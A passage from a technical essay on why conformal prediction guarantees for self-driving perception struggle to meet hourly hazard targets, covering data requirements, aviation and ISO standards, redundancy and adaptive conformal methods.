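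Their probability bound still splits α over the K steps, so each step gets a smaller share in a longer run. A smaller share raises q, which raises the limit on the error. Calibrating on the largest one-step error in each run would avoid the split, but the calibration runs would have to last K steps.

### What the calibration runs must look like

A run-level score covers only as much time as the recordings, so a threshold calibrated on runs of 100 samples gives no guarantee for sample 101. Weisman and colleagues leave longer runs to future work. Jahanshahi and Chen note that changing the sampling interval also requires a new calibration.

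The recordings must also include the true state, which the deployed vehicle never observes. A simulator provides it automatically. On a real vehicle, the engineer needs a second, more accurate measuring system for the calibration runs, and its errors must be small compared with the bound.

The controller must also be the same, because it determines where the vehicle goes and therefore which errors occur. Geng and colleagues meet this condition because they use the bounds only to check a fixed controller. Jahanshahi and Chen's controller depends on the threshold, which can cause the same closed-loop distribution shift as pedestrians reacting to a robot, so they recalibrate until the threshold stops changing. In their example, the steering commands cancel out of the estimation error, so the threshold does not depend on the controller. With a camera whose errors depend on the view, it would.

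The union bound is useful here because it can extend results from short recordings to a longer run. If the distribution of the system's states no longer changes, Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues' one-step threshold is valid at any later time. An engineer can then calibrate it on single steps and bound the chance of a miss over k steps by kα.

The single steps still have to be independent examples. When Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues drew them independently from the steady pattern, one-step coverage was 97.5%, exactly the target, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across repetitions. When they took consecutive steps from one long run, average coverage fell to 92.5% and the standard deviation rose to 7.1 points.

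## An hour of driving against a hazard target

The test runs in the perception experiments lasted seconds, but a vehicle in service drives for hours. Engineers therefore usually state a hazard target, the highest acceptable rate of a dangerous event, per hour of operation. A vehicle with three modules that each make ten predictions a second makes 108,000 predictions an hour. If the engineer calibrates each prediction at 1%, the union bound on the chance of at least one miss passes 1 after 3.4 seconds. If the true miss rate is 1%, the vehicle averages 1,080 misses an hour.

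An illustrative target of 10^-8 per hour, or one dangerous event in 100 million hours, is about 100 billion times smaller than that. Replacing the union bound closes only part of this gap. Without further assumptions, any method needs about 100 million hours of recorded driving to support such a target.

### What the official targets cover

One of the strictest targets comes from aircraft certification. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition should be on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less.

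This number comes from a Bonferroni split. When British officials certified Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about 10^-6 per flight hour and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10^-7 per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Analysing every hazard to check this total was impractical, so the officials assumed there were at most 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10^-9 per hour.

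The FAA does not treat 10^-9 as a goal for the accident rate, and a calculation that meets it is not enough for certification. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable.

For cars, the closest equivalent is ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics. Its most demanding safety class allows at most ten random hardware failures per billion hours, or 10^-8 per hour, and the next two classes allow ten times as many (Texas Instruments, 2020). These limits cover failures such as a broken chip but exclude systematic ones, such as design errors. ISO (2018) notes that the hardware part of the standard does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken. The limits therefore do not cover a neural network that overlooks a pedestrian while running on a working chip. The illustrative target of 10^-8 equals the strictest hardware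 limit, but ISO 26262 does not apply that limit to perception errors.

The target can also be compared with the death rate from human driving. US roads had 42,795 deaths in 2022, or 1.35 per 100 million miles, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey, 2015* (2018) found that drivers average 31.5 miles and 50.6 minutes of driving a day, or about 37 miles per hour. At that speed, the death rate is about 5 × 10^-7 per hour of driving, 50 times the illustrative target.

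### The data needed for one hour

Splitting an error probability of 10^-8 equally among the 108,000 predictions leaves about 9.3 × 10^-14 for each. The minimum calibration size is then about 1.1 × 10^13 examples. Because predictions within an hour depend on one another, each example is an hour-long recording, and together the recordings would last more than a billion years.

Joint calibration on whole hours needs about 10^8 hours of driving, or 11,400 years. This eliminates the factor of 108,000 that comes from splitting the error budget across modules and time steps. The hazard target alone still requires this many hours, because a new hour is worse than all n recorded hours with probability 1/(n+1).

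Cutting the recordings into shorter pieces does not help, even if the pieces are independent:

| What counts as one calibration example | Share of the target | Examples needed | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole hour, with a separate threshold for each prediction | 9.3 × 10^-14 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^13 hours |
| A single prediction, with one threshold per module | 9.3 × 10^-14 | 1.1 × 10^13 per module | 3 × 10^8 hours |
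| A 2.5-second run, jointly calibrated | 6.9 × 10^-12 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 10^8 hours |
| A whole hour, jointly calibrated | 10^-8 | 10^8 | 10^8 hours |

Shorter pieces give more examples per recorded hour, but the guarantee must then cover more pieces per hour of driving, so the two effects cancel. The second row takes three times as long as the last two because the target is divided among the three modules.

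Even with enough recordings, the regions might be too large to use. Suppose a margin of one metre gives a 1% miss rate. Reducing that rate to 9.3 × 10^-14 requires a margin of 2.9 metres if the errors are normally distributed, 6.5 metres if they are exponentially distributed, and about 330 kilometres if the chance of exceeding a given error is inversely proportional to its square. An engineer could extrapolate from a distribution fitted to a smaller sample, but the choice of distribution would largely determine the margin, and the sample would contain no errors of the size that matters.

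### Testing and fleet data

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same obstacle in software engineering. Its example is a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight. If the system processes ten inputs a second, the failure probability per input has to be about 2.8 × 10^-15. The calculation assumes that failures on different inputs are independent, but at such small probabilities the union bound gives practically the same answer. A system that just meets the requirement fails about once in 10^10 hours, so even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for one failure is 114 years.

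They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs. For one program, the fitted trend reached the required rate only after programmers had removed 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars. If a vehicle avoids failure in any given mile with probability R, the number of failure-free miles needed to show this with confidence C is

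n = ln(1−C) / ln(R).

A vehicle has to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

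The same formula applies to a calibration-conditional guarantee that uses the largest error as its threshold, with calibration examples in place of miles. For the hour of driving, 95% confidence therefore raises the minimum from 10^8 to 3 × 10^8 hours. A crash in test driving counts against the vehicle, whereas conformal calibration enlarges the regions until they cover the bad hour.

The next table gives the minimum recording time for joint calibration without the extra confidence. It counts every hour with a miss as an hour with the harmful event and converts road rates to hourly rates at 37 miles per hour. The injury and crash rates come from Kalra and Paddock.

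| Rate to match | Per hour | Hours of recordings | Years of non-stop driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition (FAA) | 10^-9 | 10^9 | 114,000 |
| Random hardware failures, strictest class (ISO 26262) | 10^-8 | 10^8 | 11,400 |
| All catastrophic system failures (Concorde) | 10^-7 | 10^7 | 1,140 |
| US road deaths, 2022 | 5 × 10^-7 | 2 million | 230 |
| Reported US road injuries, 2013 | 2.9 × 10^-5 | 35,000 | 4 |
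| Reported US road crashes, 2013 | 7.1 × 10^-5 | 14,000 | 1.6 |

Large fleets have made it practical to collect much more driving data. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, collecting 10^8 hours of driving would take between 12 and 19 years, for average speeds of 25 to 37 miles per hour. The software would have to stay the same throughout, and calibration would also need the true positions of all the objects whose motion the cars predicted.

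Measuring the rate of common events takes far less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 64 crashes for Waymo and about 203 expected for human drivers, a difference far too large to be chance.

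A system can be safe on average and still be dangerous in particular conditions. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the US in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. A marginal guarantee can likewise hold while errors are frequent in one condition, because it averages over all the conditions in the calibration data.

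Simulation can supply the hours faster. Ten thousand simulated vehicles running in real time would produce 10^8 hours in about 14 months. But the calibrated guarantee would then cover only simulated hours, and any difference from real driving adds to the bound. If the simulated probability of some hour-long event is off by up to 0.1 percentage points, the bound for real roads is about 0.1% per hour, 100,000 times the target.

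### Why short guarantees do not chain

The pedestrian experiments guaranteed 95% joint coverage over 2.5 seconds. An hour contains 1,440 such periods, so the guarantee allows an average of 72 failed forecasts an hour. The total is the same if the robot replans at every step. With steps of an eighth of a second, it makes 28,800 one-step forecasts an hour, each with an allowed error rate of 0.25%.

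Over-coverage reduces this number but does not change the conclusion. At the miss rate observed in the 2023 pedestrian experiment, about six forecasts an hour would fail. Joint calibration would remove most of the unused budget, bringing the true rate close to the full 72 an hour. A tighter method gives smaller regions for the same 2.5-second guarantee, but it does not make an hour of driving safer.

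Assuming the forecasts were independent would not help either. If each held with a probability of exactly 95%, the chance that all 1,440 held would be about 10^-32.

### Faster sampling

The size of the sum also depends on how often the vehicle makes predictions. If each module makes 100 predictions a second instead of 10, the expected number of misses at a 1% miss rate rises from 1,080 to 10,800 an hour, even if the vehicle follows the same path among the same pedestrians.

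Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, showed that this can badly distort a risk estimate. They considered a robot with normally distributed noise that follows a planned path past obstacles. Planners commonly estimate the collision risk by adding the collision probabilities at waypoints along the path. For any fixed path, every point has a collision probability of at least some ε > 0, so the sum over k waypoints is at least kε and grows without limit as k increases. If the planner instead treats collisions at different waypoints as independent, the estimate approaches 1.

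In the examples, the true risk was about 1%, and both estimates were wrong by hundreds of percent even with few waypoints. A refined version that conditions each probability on the previous waypoint being collision-free could still be wrong by a factor of five or more.

The sum grows with the sampling rate because it counts the same bad episode many times. Suppose each episode lasts half a second. The 1,080 misses at ten predictions a second then form 216 episodes of five misses each, and the 10,800 misses at 100 predictions a second form the same 216 episodes of 50 misses each. The simplest tree bound for a chain of classifiers subtracts the overlaps between neighbouring time steps, so it counts episodes instead of misses. Its result barely depends on the sampling rate, as long as errors change slowly between samples. But 216 episodes an hour is still far above any hazard target.

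If the hourly error budget is fixed, faster sampling instead reduces each prediction's share of it. Splitting the budget equally over 1,080,000 predictions requires about 1.1 × 10^14 hour-long recordings, ten times as many as before, while joint calibration still requires 10^8.

Sampling less often reduces the sum but leaves longer gaps between samples. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs*, a 2016 paper on fast motion planning, notes that sums over waypoints are not guaranteed to overestimate the risk, because they ignore collisions between waypoints.

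Janson and colleagues avoid both problems by simulating whole paths and counting those with a collision. The relative error is about 1/√(mp) for m simulations and a true risk p. Estimating a 1% risk to within 10% therefore takes about 10,000 simulations, and estimating a risk of 10^-8 takes about 10^10. Janson and colleagues reduce the number of simulations needed by shifting the simulated noise towards the obstacles and weighting each path to correct for the shift. Calculating the weights requires knowing the noise distribution, whereas conformal prediction is designed to work without that knowledge.

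### Harmless misses

An obvious objection to these calculations is that most misses hurt nobody. In Calafiore's control problem, for example, the chance of exceeding the safety limit was never much more than a quarter of the chance of a miss.

The hazard target requires a much smaller fraction. With 1,080 misses an hour, at most one in about 10^11 may cause harm. Showing this with 95% confidence would require observing about 3 × 10^11 misses, none of them harmful. That would take about 3 × 10^8 hours, the same as testing the vehicle directly.

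An engineer can estimate the fraction of misses that cause harm from parts that are easier to measure. Suppose one miss in 1,000 concerns someone in the vehicle's path, one in 100 of those lasts long enough to affect the steering, and emergency braking fails in one of 1,000 such cases. The product is one harmful event in 10^8 misses, or about 10^-5 an hour, which is still 1,000 times the target. Each figure also has to hold for the cases that remain after the previous ones are applied. Fog makes misses more frequent and longer, and it can also impair emergency braking, so multiplying fractions measured separately in clear weather can give a result that is much too small.

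FAA guidance limits this kind of reasoning in aviation. An engineer who combines the probability of an outside condition with that of a system failure must take care that the two are independent or that the calculation accounts for their dependence. For a specific condition that the aircraft is designed to handle, such as landing in very low visibility, the engineer should usually assume a probability of 1. By the same logic, the calculation for a car designed to drive among pedestrians should assume that it meets them in every hour of driving.

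### Redundant channels

Redundancy could bring a much larger reduction. Suppose a vehicle has two separate perception channels, each with a dangerous failure in one hour out of 10,000, and is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, this happens with probability 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8. Calibrating or testing each channel to 10^-4 takes about 10,000 hours, rather than the 100 million needed to reach 10^-8 directly.

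The saving depends on the two channels failing independently. With a correlation of only 0.01 between the failures, the probability that both channels fail is about 10^-6, or 100 times the target.

Butler and Finelli give a similar example with three versions of a program that vote on each output. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system makes one run a second. If the failures are independent, the probability of a system failure is about 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour. Without independence, they put it anywhere from zero to about 10^-2. (The upper limit can be halved to about 0.5%, because a system failure needs at least two versions to fail.)

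Evidence from real programs suggests that failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Learned models can have the same problem. In the study of network attacks, using different language models for the two stages did not make the stages less likely to miss together.

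Testing can reveal strong dependence but cannot rule out the weak dependence that matters here. Suppose each version fails about once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, but the true rate would be about 10^-7.

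Engineers can support a claim that hardware failures are independent by physically separating components, for example with separate housings and power supplies. If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. A camera and a laser scanner have separate electronics, but they operate in the same fog, and their networks may have been trained on the same labelled recordings. Separating the electronics therefore does little to show that their perception errors are independent.

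### Controlling the average number of misses

Adaptive conformal prediction changes its regions while the vehicle is driving, so it needs neither exchangeable data nor a large calibration set. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use it to keep a robot clear of moving obstacles. At each step t, the robot sets its region from recent errors at a level α_t, then observes whether the region missed. The next level is

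α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a learning rate. With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.99 percentage points, which enlarges the next region. Each step without a miss raises it by 0.01 points.

Adding up these changes over T steps gives an exact count:

number of misses = αT + (first level − last level)/γ.

The level stays between −γ and 1+γ, because below 0 the region becomes infinite and cannot miss, and above 1 it becomes empty and always misses. For one module with 36,000 predictions an hour and a starting level of 1%, the number of misses is therefore between 260 and 362, however the pedestrians behave.

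This is a strong result about the average, but it gives little assurance that an hour of driving is safe. The rule keeps the number of misses close to αT from above and below, so it also ensures that hundreds occur. Choosing a tiny α does not solve this, because the upper limit on the number of misses, αT + 1 + (first level)/γ, is always above one and so can never show that an hour without a miss is likely.

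The misses can also cluster. If the errors keep shrinking for five minutes, for instance as a road empties, the level can climb to 31%. The rule then allows up to 32 misses in a row, lasting 3.2 seconds, before the region becomes infinite.

Dixit and colleagues set out to keep the robot safe with a chosen probability at every time step. Their theorem guarantees this only for the average over time steps, and it assumes that the planner always finds a feasible plan. They tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a flying frisbee, with 1,000 simulations at each of two levels:

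| | α = 2.5% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a feasible plan | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| The same with a standard Kalman filter | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Feasible simulations in which the drone avoided the frisbee | 99.2% | 100% |

The drone could pass closer to the frisbee than it could with the other methods, but sudden changes in region size more often left it without a plan. Dixit and colleagues suggest a backup controller for these cases. At their rate of 20 plans a second, a 2.5% miss rate would mean about 1,800 misses an hour.

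Later versions adapt better but control the same kind of average. One runs several learning rates in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. Dixit and colleagues used it in the frisbee test. These methods are useful when traffic changes or pedestrians react to the vehicle, because the limit on the number of misses still holds. But the engineer also needs a separate safety system that can cope with the misses, including several in quick succession.
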